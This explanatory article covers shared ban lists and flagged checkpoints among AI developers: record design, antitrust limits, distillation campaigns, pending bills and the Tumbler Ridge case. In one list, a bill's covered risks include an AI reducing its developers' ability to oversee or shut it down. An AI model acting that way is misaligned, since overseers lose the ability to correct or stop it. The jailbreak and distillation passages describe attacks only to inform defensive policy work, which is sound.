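# Shared databases of banned users and flagged model checkpoints across AI developers

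## What a shared list of banned users or flagged models is

A shared list of banned users or flagged models is a set of records that several organisations can add to or check. It lets one organisation act on what another has found out about a person or a model file. The organisations are AI developers (companies that train AI models and offer access to them) and websites where people publish model files for download.

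As of late 2026, the public record shows no shared database of banned users among AI developers, though a confidential one could exist. Several large developers do exchange information about threats. Separate companies already have the parts needed to build a shared list (bans, reasons, appeals, identity checks), and it is possible to describe fairly exactly how those parts would have to fit together.

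### Where a ban or a takedown stops

A ban is a developer's decision to close an account and refuse its holder further service. The ban is meant for the person, but the developer can only close accounts, so the person may return through another one. This is called ban evasion. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, forbids getting around a ban "through the use of a different account", new or existing, and also forbids giving access to someone the company has already banned. The policy covers only Anthropic's services, so a person banned by Anthropic breaks none of its rules by signing up with OpenAI. This isn't ban evasion, because OpenAI has not banned that person, and OpenAI has no way to tell them from any other new customer unless somebody informs it of the ban.

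Model files pose a similar problem. A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A website that takes down a checkpoint removes only its own copy. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would remove models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, which users had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, a much larger host. Civitai's decision did not bind Hugging Face, which had a rule against sexual content made without consent but none that explicitly forbade models of real people.

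Removing a file and banning its uploader are also separate decisions, so a list of flagged checkpoints would not double as a list of banned users. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* followed up on users the outlet had identified in an earlier investigation and found that most still appeared to have accounts after Hugging Face removed some or all of their content.

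### What a record contains

A record is one entry in the list, giving who or what an organisation flagged, when, why and on what evidence. It first needs an identifier, which for a person might be an email address, a telephone number, a payment token, a network address or an identity document. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic has begun to request identity documents from some users. A network address identifies a person less precisely than an identity document does, because a whole household or office may share it.

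A spreadsheet of models deleted from Civitai is a real example of what a checkpoint record can contain. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, gave it to 404 Media. It lists each model's name, old link and file hash (a short value computed from the file, which changes if any bit of the file changes). The outlet's reporter used it to trace copies of the models on Hugging Face, where they had generic names such as "Test model" and a search for the original names would have found nothing. Identifiers like these are enough to find a file, but they don't give another site grounds for removing it.

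The reason field has to state the ground for the ban, because an entry reading only "banned" would mislead. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists several grounds, including repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. Someone banned for their location may be of no concern to a second developer, which may well serve that country. Policies also differ, so a serious offence at one company could be permitted at another. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers' limits on inaccurate content varied widely, and that eight of the developers it surveyed had no explicit rule against training another model on their models' outputs, which Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited.

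The remaining fields help the recipient decide how much weight to give the entry. Evidence might be a summary of what the person did, or a sample of it. A confidence rating would distinguish an automated flag from a conclusion an investigator reached after reading the account's history. Dates matter because telephone numbers and network addresses pass to new holders, and because some reasons for a ban lapse. For example, Business Today lists being under 18 among Anthropic's grounds for a ban, and a record made on that ground should expire when the person turns 18. A file hash does not go out of date in this way, though the judgment attached to it may.

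### From detection to correction

A record begins with *detection*, when a developer notices conduct that may break its rules, so conduct that goes unnoticed is never listed. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) pointed out that a company serving its models over the internet can enforce its terms by banning people only if it monitors their use in detail, and that the extent of such monitoring was unclear. Anthropic now says that a dedicated team handles detection and monitoring.

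Anthropic then makes a *decision*, which may be to warn the user, throttle or limit the service, or suspend or end access. A reviewer can ban an innocent customer or let a dangerous one off with a warning. If a shared list includes only bans, it will omit a user whom one developer has only throttled, even if another would have closed the account for the same conduct.

*Recording* means writing the decision down in a form others can use, and it fails when a field is missing or wrong. *Forwarding* means sending the record to the shared list or to another organisation. It fails when a company sends nothing, sends the record too late, or removes so much to protect privacy that the entry is useless.

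*Matching* means deciding whether a new account or file corresponds to a record. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), a study of Wikipedia, calls the banned account the parent and the later one the child, and treats pairing them as a separate task from predicting who will evade a ban and from spotting evasion early. A false match links a record to the wrong person or model, while a missed match is a failure to link a returning person or a copied model to its record.

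A correct match has no effect until the second organisation takes *action*, for instance by refusing the account, asking for identification or watching the account more closely. It won't act if nobody reads the alert or if its own rules give it no reason to. Hugging Face, for example, could have had a perfect list of what Civitai deleted and still left every copy in place.

*Correction* comes last and means removing or amending a record that turns out to be wrong or out of date. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal for January to June 2026. Overturned bans equalled about 11% of appeals, but this is not an estimate of how many bans were mistaken, because most holders of banned accounts did not appeal and those who did are unlikely to be typical. These figures also count accounts rather than people, and one person can hold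 many accounts. If Anthropic had sent all its bans to a shared list, it would have had to issue about 230 corrections a day, and every organisation that had copied the original entries would have had to apply them. If a recipient misses a correction, a customer whom Anthropic has cleared stays locked out elsewhere.

### Gaps that look the same from outside

Suppose a developer bans someone for trying to write malware, and a month later the same person is doing the same thing at a second developer. This apparent failure of information sharing could have at least three causes, each with a different remedy.

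The record may have been *incomplete*. Perhaps the first developer noted only a throwaway email address, or omitted the reason for the ban, so the second developer saw the entry but couldn't use it. Better record-keeping would fix this. Or the first developer may have had a full and accurate record but *never forwarded* it, perhaps out of legal caution or because passing it on was nobody's job. Better software would not help there, but an agreement or a change in the law might. Or the record may have been *forwarded but not matched*, meaning it was on the list with usable details but the second developer's check failed to connect it with the new account.

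It can be hard to tell an incomplete record from a missed match, because a record with poor identifiers is hard to match. A workable test is whether a competent check could have made the link from the fields that arrived. If it could not, the fault lies in the original record or in what somebody removed from it before it arrived.

The gaps also have different effects on coverage, the share of cases belonging on a list that are actually on it. Coverage falls when nobody detects or forwards a case, but not when a check misses a match, because the record is still on the list. The number of entries on a list reveals neither problem, because it leaves out both the cases that never reached the list and the people the check missed.

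### A worked example

The rates for the separate stages multiply, so the combined rate is lower than most people would guess from them. The example below uses invented figures and starts with 1,000 people who misuse one developer's service and then move to a second. For simplicity, it assumes that the first developer bans everyone it detects and that each rate applies only to the people who remain after the previous stage.

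| Stage | Success rate | People remaining, of 1,000 | Share stopped if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 | 30% |
| Recording | 95% | 570 | 19% |
| Forwarding | 50% | 285 | 36% |
| Matching | 70% | about 200 | 26% |
| Action | 90% | about 180 | 20% |

The calculation is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.18, so the second developer stops about 18% of those who move to it. More than four people in five get through, even though each stage works at least half the time. Perfect forwarding would double the result to about 36%. Perfect recording would add only about one percentage point, because recording is already 95% reliable. In a chain like this, improving the weakest stage offers the largest gain, and no improvement to the later stages can raise the total above 60%, the share of people the first developer detected.

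Real cases would be messier. People who take care to avoid detection probably also take care to avoid matching, so the same people would tend to get past several stages. A developer might also forward only its most serious cases, so a forwarding rate of 5% could still cover most of the danger. The 18% counts only people stopped through the list, and the second developer's own monitoring might catch some of the others later.

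### Precision and recall

Recall and precision are two standard measures of how well matching works. Recall is the share of true cases that a check finds. If 1,000 people on the list open new accounts and the check links 700 of them to their records, recall is 70% and the check has missed 300 matches. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare the true cases are.

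In another invented case, a developer receives a million new accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people on the list. The check finds 700 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, or 999 accounts. Only 41% of the 1,699 flagged accounts therefore belong to people on the list, and a developer that refused them all would turn away more innocent customers than banned ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct matches to about 88%.

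Recall figures also need a stated denominator. The table's 70% for matching is the share caught among people whose records reached the list. The same system stops 18% of all the people who moved to the second developer, and a company could report either figure as its success rate.

### Threat information, incident reports and police referrals

Several existing practices are easily confused with a shared list. The most similar is the exchange of general threat information, which describes methods, tools and groups. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans and generated posts criticising US data centres. OpenAI banned the accounts. Another developer can learn from this description what to look for, but cannot tell from it alone whether a new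 customer held one of the banned accounts. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes OpenAI as saying that it will "where appropriate, share insights with partners", but the quotation does not specify whether those insights ever include details of particular users.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share threat information, comes closer. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives "potential threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators" as examples of what members may exchange. An indicator is a technical trace of an actor, such as a network address or a payment token, and could identify a banned user in a record. The agreement therefore appears to let members exchange some of the information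 a shared list would contain. However, the Forum does not describe a standing database of banned users or a routine for checking new accounts against other members' bans.

The Frontier Model Forum defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying safety or security incident has occurred. A company usually sends such a report to the authority after an event crosses a set threshold, whereas companies in a sharing scheme exchange information with one another continuously. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It has a practical reason to keep the two separate, because companies would share less if joining a sharing scheme exposed them to reporting duties.

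Recent proposals for new registers also concern events. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. About 400 researchers have called for an international body with a registry of significant security incidents, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Neither proposal, as reported, includes a register of banned customers.

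Referring a user to the police is a separate decision from a ban, with a much higher bar. OpenAI's internal standard is an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026). A company can therefore ban a user and tell no one. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in June 2025 with the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, and that its leaders judged the case to fall below the standard. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. Companies report child abuse material separately. Anthropic made 15,079 reports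 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the same six months in which it banned 11.4 million accounts.

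## What AI developers share, and how competition law limits it

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about attacks on their models and the models' dangerous capabilities. This is the closest thing AI developers have to a shared list. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement do not show members sharing records of banned users. The Forum's director has said that competition law made members cautious even about discussing abusive customers who copy models.

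### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and poisoned training data. Threats involve "unauthorized access or manipulation" of frontier models and include the potential threat actors and indicators mentioned earlier. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

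Only the threats category concerns people, and it is narrower than the phrase "potential threat actors" suggests, because the threat has to be to the model. It easily covers someone who floods a service with requests in order to copy the model. A person who uses a chatbot to write scam letters is harder to include, because the threat is to the people who receive the letters, while the chatbot is working normally and nobody has broken into it. The Forum describes the sharing as "narrowly scoped" and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. That is hard to reconcile with a broader reading in which any banned person who returns has "unauthorized access", whatever the ban was for, since the category would then include every case of ban evasion.

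The agreement also restricts what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, most of them about improving models, tests, safeguards and internal procedures. Two could involve banned users: "threat actor profiling" and improving systems that detect unauthorised access or misuse. A company that received a network address from a rival could therefore look for that address among its own customers and close an account under its own rules. Refusing a customer is not on the list, but the list does not rule it out as a next step. The brief gives no example of a member sending account-level records.

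Only the Forum's six members take part in the agreement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, nor any startup is a member. The Forum has said it will pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. For now, if all six members banned someone and reported that person to one another, the person could still sign up with SpaceXAI, and the company would receive no alert under the agreement.

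### What companies have exchanged so far

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which states that members have "successfully shared the covered information" and names security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. All of these are about models rather than people. Threat actors and indicators appear in the update only as examples of what members may share. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or mention any company closing an account because of information from another member. The May brief attributes "concrete safety and security improvements" to the sharing but gives no further detail.

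The Forum also said that, before the agreement, it arranged briefings on material its members had published, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. Such briefings, like the published reports, need not identify the accounts involved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, also from February 2026, is a better sign that companies have shared information about particular actors. It describes three campaigns of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic traced each campaign to a specific laboratory, using network addresses, details of the requests and traces of the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, "industry partners" that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed the attribution. Two companies can't establish that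 they have seen the same actor unless one tells the other something fairly specific, so Anthropic or its partners presumably shared some identifying information. Anthropic did not name the partners or describe what it exchanged with them. The partners may have been cloud companies rather than rival developers, and the exchange may have happened outside the Forum.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. The sharing was limited, and according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Bloomberg also reported that the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to exchange.

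In a memorandum issued on 23 April, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the government's commitments to tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, enable companies to coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and explore ways of holding the foreign actors accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) likewise described a plan to promote wider sharing among American developers. By naming actors, the government would supply some of what a shared list holds. But a memorandum to federal agencies cannot change antitrust law, so the companies' own exchanges were legally no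 safer than before.

### The data that CNAS proposed sharing

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described what a fuller exchange might contain. Its paper, *Adversarial Distillation*, starts from the problem that each company sees only its own part of a campaign. A distiller might send some requests to OpenAI directly and others to the same model through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and no single company would see all of them.

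Contracts also limit what developers can see. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of what that customer does, even though both companies belong to the Forum. Other companies sell access to many developers' models through a single connection and may use their own credentials with each developer, so thousands of customers can look like one. Any of these intermediaries could hold the information that links a new account to an earlier ban.

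CNAS proposed that companies exchange four kinds of data:

- account indicators, which could include email addresses, payment cards, billing addresses and the age of an account;
- network origins, such as the address a request comes from and whether it fits the country on the account;
- behavioural patterns, such as very high volumes, the same template across many accounts, or a sudden switch to a new model on the day of its release;
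- hashed prompts, in which a hash stands in for the text of a suspicious request.

The first two kinds are close to the identifiers in an ordinary ban record. For the last, which is less familiar, each company would compute hashes of suspicious prompts and post them to a common database, as an industry forum does for terrorist content. If two companies posted the same hash, they would know that both had received the same text, without either disclosing it. Prompts are harder to hide than the other signals because a reseller can conceal who a customer is and where the requests come from, but must still send the prompt to the model. However, a distiller could avoid a match by varying the wording, which would change the hash.

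The exchange CNAS proposed would be the closest thing yet to a shared list of banned users, but it would cover only distillation on behalf of foreign adversaries. CNAS wanted no legal protection for sharing personal information about legitimate users. It suggested the Forum as a possible home, provided that it admitted xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the intermediaries. It also asked whether the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose customer records for this purpose, which is a question of privacy law, separate from antitrust.

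### Two accounts of the work on distillation

Two days after the CNAS report, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee. He described the Forum's channel as an established success and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In a footnote, he added that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable".

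He was much blunter in the remarks Just Security quotes. He said members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This hardly matches the alliance described in Bloomberg's headline two months earlier.

The two accounts can mostly be reconciled. Bloomberg's sources described sharing aimed at detecting distillation, and Meserole conceded that members had cautiously discussed identifying it. He denied that they had discussed a joint response, and Bloomberg's opening account of the sharing doesn't describe one. Anthropic's use of partners to confirm an attribution is also a form of identification. The accounts differ mainly on how much sharing took place. Meserole spoke on the record and was better placed than anyone to know what passed through the Forum,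 whereas Bloomberg relied on unnamed people. But Meserole had a reason to stress the obstacles, since he was asking for clearer guidance, though he told Congress that he was not advocating specific measures. His remarks also don't rule out private discussions between two companies.

Most likely, a few developers in early 2026 compared notes on what distillation looks like, and sometimes on who was behind it, and each then decided alone what to do. A list of distillers that every member checks before opening an account would have required the conversation that, according to Meserole, had not taken place.

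### Why a common ban list raises antitrust questions

American antitrust law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers, but it is much stricter about agreements between competitors. OpenAI can generally decide on its own to refuse an account to somebody it hears has been writing malware. But if OpenAI and Google agree that neither will serve anybody the other has banned, they jointly shut that person out of part of the market, which lawyers call a group boycott. A customer whom one company treats badly can normally go to its rival, and the agreement takes that option away.

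Whether a shared list amounts to a boycott depends largely on its rules. Members are exchanging facts when each entry states what a person did and each member investigates and decides for itself. But if the rules oblige every member to refuse anyone on the list, the members have agreed on whom to serve. The case is harder to classify when no rule requires refusal but every company's software automatically rejects listed people. The members could say they never agreed to do this, and a rejected customer could reply that the effect is the same and that everyone who joined knew it.

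The information shared can also raise antitrust concerns by itself. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that sharing cyber threat information should not normally raise such concerns. According to CNAS, they reasoned that this information is technical and limited, and does not include competitively sensitive matters such as prices. A stolen card number clearly fits that description, but a record of a large business customer might not, because it reveals to a rival who was buying, and perhaps how much.

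Distillation is the hardest case because both the argument for a shared list and the antitrust objection to it are strongest there. A ban for distillation can amount to a ban for building a rival product. The customer might be a foreign laboratory with thousands of false accounts, or a startup with one account that thought the terms of service allowed its use. If the largest developers all refused to serve both, they would jointly deny a would-be competitor a tool it needs. They could also mistake benign use for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that people can use each of the common techniques for extracting a model's reasoning for benign reasons, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

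Courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. According to a May 2026 article in Just Security, public safety fits this test poorly because only benefits to competition count. Sharing indicators of distillation, which is a narrow exchange of technical facts, would probably pass according to the article, but only after lawyers had examined each exchange on its facts. An engineer who notices a distillation campaign in progress may not have time for that, and asking the government for an opinion in advance often takes months. In late 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by August 2026 they had issued nothing on AI security to replace them.

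How much the law is to blame is uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed, or from off-the-record remarks by AI company employees. According to Just Security's August article, commercial pressure and personal rivalry may also keep the companies from cooperating, and a company that doesn't want to help a competitor has good reason to cite its lawyers' advice. Antitrust law evidently didn't stop the Forum's members from exchanging collections of jailbreaks. But Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it matches the legal distinction between sharing facts and acting jointly quite closely, as one would expect if legal advice strongly influenced what the companies share.

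### The collaboration bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill meant to settle the question. The text is in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they exchange information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". There are six of these:

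- a hostile state, or an organisation it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security (the states are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran);
- AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes people to lose control of it, with serious consequences;
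- AI substantially reduces the ability of developers or authorities to oversee it or shut it down;
- AI improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above;
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four states.

Companies must exchange the information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing such a risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of what they do to have another purpose. A database of all bans would still have trouble meeting this requirement. If one entry in twenty concerned weapons and the rest concerned spam, its operators could hardly claim that this kind of security was its exclusive purpose. They would do better to keep a separate list for the covered risks.

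A company that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to stop other uses. For example, the security team could check new accounts against the list but would have to keep it from the sales team.

The protection is an affirmative defence, so a rejected customer could still sue, and the companies would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. They might win but still have paid for years of litigation. A cautious company lawyer would value this defence less than a rule that stopped the case at the start, but more than the present uncertainty. Even if the companies had met every condition, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction against them by showing that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

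The most important clause for a ban list excludes "boycotting" from the bill's protection, along with price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging price information. Under the bill, two developers could tell each other about a distiller, but the information-sharing provision would not protect an agreement to refuse the distiller service.

A second provision may also protect such an agreement. It covers agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment or use of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. It is evidently meant to let companies jointly postpone the launch of a dangerous model. But refusing to serve a particular laboratory also limits the use of AI, and the boycott clause, as worded, applies only to the provision on sharing information. Companies could argue that a joint refusal is lawful once they have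 given notice. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary for the public, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal, so a court might well reject the argument. The notice must also describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, which would be manageable for one decision about one laboratory but very awkward for a list that changes every day.

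### Which banned users the bill would cover

The table applies the six risks to people a developer might ban. It assumes that the companies act in good faith, meet the other conditions, and only exchange records, with each deciding for itself what to do.

| Reason for the ban | Closest covered risk | Would the bill protect sharing the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling a model for a laboratory that the Chinese state controls | Distillation by a hostile state | Yes, if the threat to national security is significant |
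| Distilling a model for a private Chinese laboratory | Distillation, or unauthorised access | Uncertain |
| Distilling a model for an American startup | Unauthorised access | Probably not |
| Seeking help with a biological weapon | Weapons | Probably |
| Writing malware | Offensive cyber weapons | Depends on the malware, as the bill does not define the term |
| Card fraud or romance scams | None | No |
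| Planning a shooting | None | No |

The bill has a surprising gap for private Chinese laboratories, given that its sponsors present distillation by Chinese laboratories as the main reason for it. The first covered risk applies only if a hostile state owns, controls or directs the organisation, and companies defending a lawsuit would have to prove that. They might instead argue that the copied model would help people build cyber weapons, another covered risk, but they would have to prove that too. CNAS used a wider definition of the problem that includes any organisation under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction.

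The bill does not cover ordinary fraudsters or violent users. If OpenAI had wanted to warn other developers about the Tumbler Ridge attacker when it closed that person's account, none of the six risks would naturally have covered the warning. A banned fraudster who opens a new account is probably gaining unauthorised access, but the bill covers this only if it creates one of the listed dangers or benefits one of the four states.

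The bill does not make exchanges outside its scope illegal. For those, companies would rely on the ordinary rule of reason and their own lawyers' advice, as they do now. The antitrust risk of sharing a fraudster's payment details may be small anyway, since telling a second company that a card is stolen seems unlikely to harm competition. Still, most bans are likely to fall outside the bill, because almost certainly only a small fraction of the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans involve weapons, power grids or foreign intelligence.

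### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The bill copies an earlier solution to a similar problem. According to Just Security, companies in 2014 were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC issued their reassuring statement that April. Doubts remained, so in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts private organisations from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike an agency's statement, which describes only the agency's own enforcement plans, a statute can stop private lawsuits and claims under state law.

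The 2015 Act probably helps with some banned users. If somebody uses an AI model to break into computer networks, the technical traces of the attack closely resemble the threat indicators Congress had in mind. Distillation fits less well, in CNAS's view, because a distiller abuses a commercial service without needing malware or a break-in. Scams and threats of violence fit even less well. The Act also lists conduct it does not permit, including boycotting and the exchange of customer lists, the second of which is not on the 2026 bill's list. Congress presumably did not have in mind a list of former customers banned for hacking, but a cautious lawyer would still take the wording into account.

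The Act may also have expired. The May 2026 article in Just Security gave its expiry date as 30 September 2026, so a company relying on the Act in December 2026 would need to confirm that Congress has renewed it.

### A public list of attackers

Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would have the government make a list itself. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026. It would require officials to determine within 180 days which foreign "entities of concern" had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with networks of false accounts, and to name them on a public AI Model Extraction Attackers List. The original bill assigned this work to the State Department, but the committee reassigned it to the Commerce Department, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

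A government list avoids part of the antitrust problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI could each read the same public list and refuse a laboratory on it without needing to agree on anything. But the list would name organisations, and an organisation that distils through false accounts does not sign up under its own name, so a developer would not know which of its customers to refuse. Listing an organisation would also not necessarily oblige developers to refuse it. Listing could lead to sanctions, or to a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. But CNAS notes that the department does not currently treat access to a model over the internet as an export it controls, so American companies might still be able to serve an organisation on the Entity List.

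The bill would set up a voluntary channel for developers to report attacks to the Department of Commerce. These reports could become a central, government-held collection of account records. However, the bill does not address the antitrust and privacy questions that arise when developers share with one another, which IAPS counts among the bill's four main gaps. IAPS suggests that the official assessment investigate those legal barriers first, and that any remedy be narrow enough to preserve competition in the industry.

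### Criticism and progress of the bills

The most detailed objections to H.R. 8283 come from a supporter, Maldonado, who wants Congress to pass it with changes. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, she objects that its definition of extraction relies on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A developer could expose new conduct to federal sanctions by editing its own terms. She would punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The government would probably rely on what AI companies told it, and an organisation named in error would have trouble contesting a case it could not see, so she proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing. She also asks for explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. These requests are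 sensible, and a private list would need the same safeguards at least as much. Industry groups worry about the cost of compliance for cloud providers.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether this would strengthen the largest firms. Amodei's proposal differs from the Schiff and Banks bill, but the worry applies to both. Supporters of the bill reply that its protection is open to companies of any size and that its conditions make abuse very unlikely. Just Security's August article makes this case, and discloses that the Law Reform Institute, through which its writers had developed their own proposal, advised the sponsors. However, large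 companies could still refuse to admit a startup that may lawfully join a list, and the bill does not require anyone to tell customers that they are on one.

Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the Schiff and Banks bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), shows only its introduction in July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, but the bill still needed to pass both chambers. Either bill could advance as part of a larger law. H.R. 8283 could have been added to the annual defence bill, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to add antitrust relief to the defence bill as well. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*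 (Johnson, 2026) described another proposal, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter distillation.

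## Reported cases in which a banned user came back

Most public evidence about banned users returning to AI services comes from a few reported cases. OpenAI banned a user who came back without being recognised and later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Anthropic closed accounts belonging to resellers of its models, and the resellers opened new ones. OpenAI also cut off the toy maker FoloToy, which kept claiming to offer OpenAI's models, though it may not have evaded the ban.

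### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. In a letter to the Canadian government the following February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that staff reviewed the account and the company closed it, but did not tell the police because the case fell below its referral standard. About a dozen employees reportedly debated the case, and reviewers urged executives to warn the Canadian police, according to Dupré in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI is cautious about referrals because they raise privacy concerns and an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

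On 10 February 2026 the account's holder, an 18-year-old, killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and an education assistant, and then herself. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had also used a second ChatGPT account. She wrote that OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who try to open new accounts after a ban, but that it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The company then gave the account to the police.

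Going by OpenAI's description, its check failed to link the attacker's second account to her first. OpenAI had made the first record itself, so it did not depend on anyone else to forward one. It is less clear why the check failed, because O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI traced a name to an account. If the attacker had used her name on both accounts, a fairly simple comparison should have linked them months earlier. If she had used it only on the second, the June record may have contained nothing useful to compare, and the fault would lie in the record. The police or the press may also have given OpenAI other details, such as an email address.

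OpenAI could also have noticed the second account without linking it to the first. Its monitoring had flagged the first account because of what the attacker wrote, and this did not require identifying her. She may have written nothing on the second account that warranted a flag, or the monitoring may have missed what she wrote.

The victims' families dispute that OpenAI banned her in any real sense. In lawsuits filed in California in April 2026, they allege that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has closed for dangerous behaviour how to return to the service, including by opening another account, according to AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026). Dupré quotes their claim that the safeguards OpenAI described after the attack "did not fail; they did not exist". If the families are right, OpenAI closed an account without seriously trying to exclude its holder,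 and the failure lies in that original decision rather than in matching. O'Leary's description of a detection system contradicts them, but she was defending her employer just over two weeks after the attack. No court had tested the claims at the time, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

### The decision not to call the police

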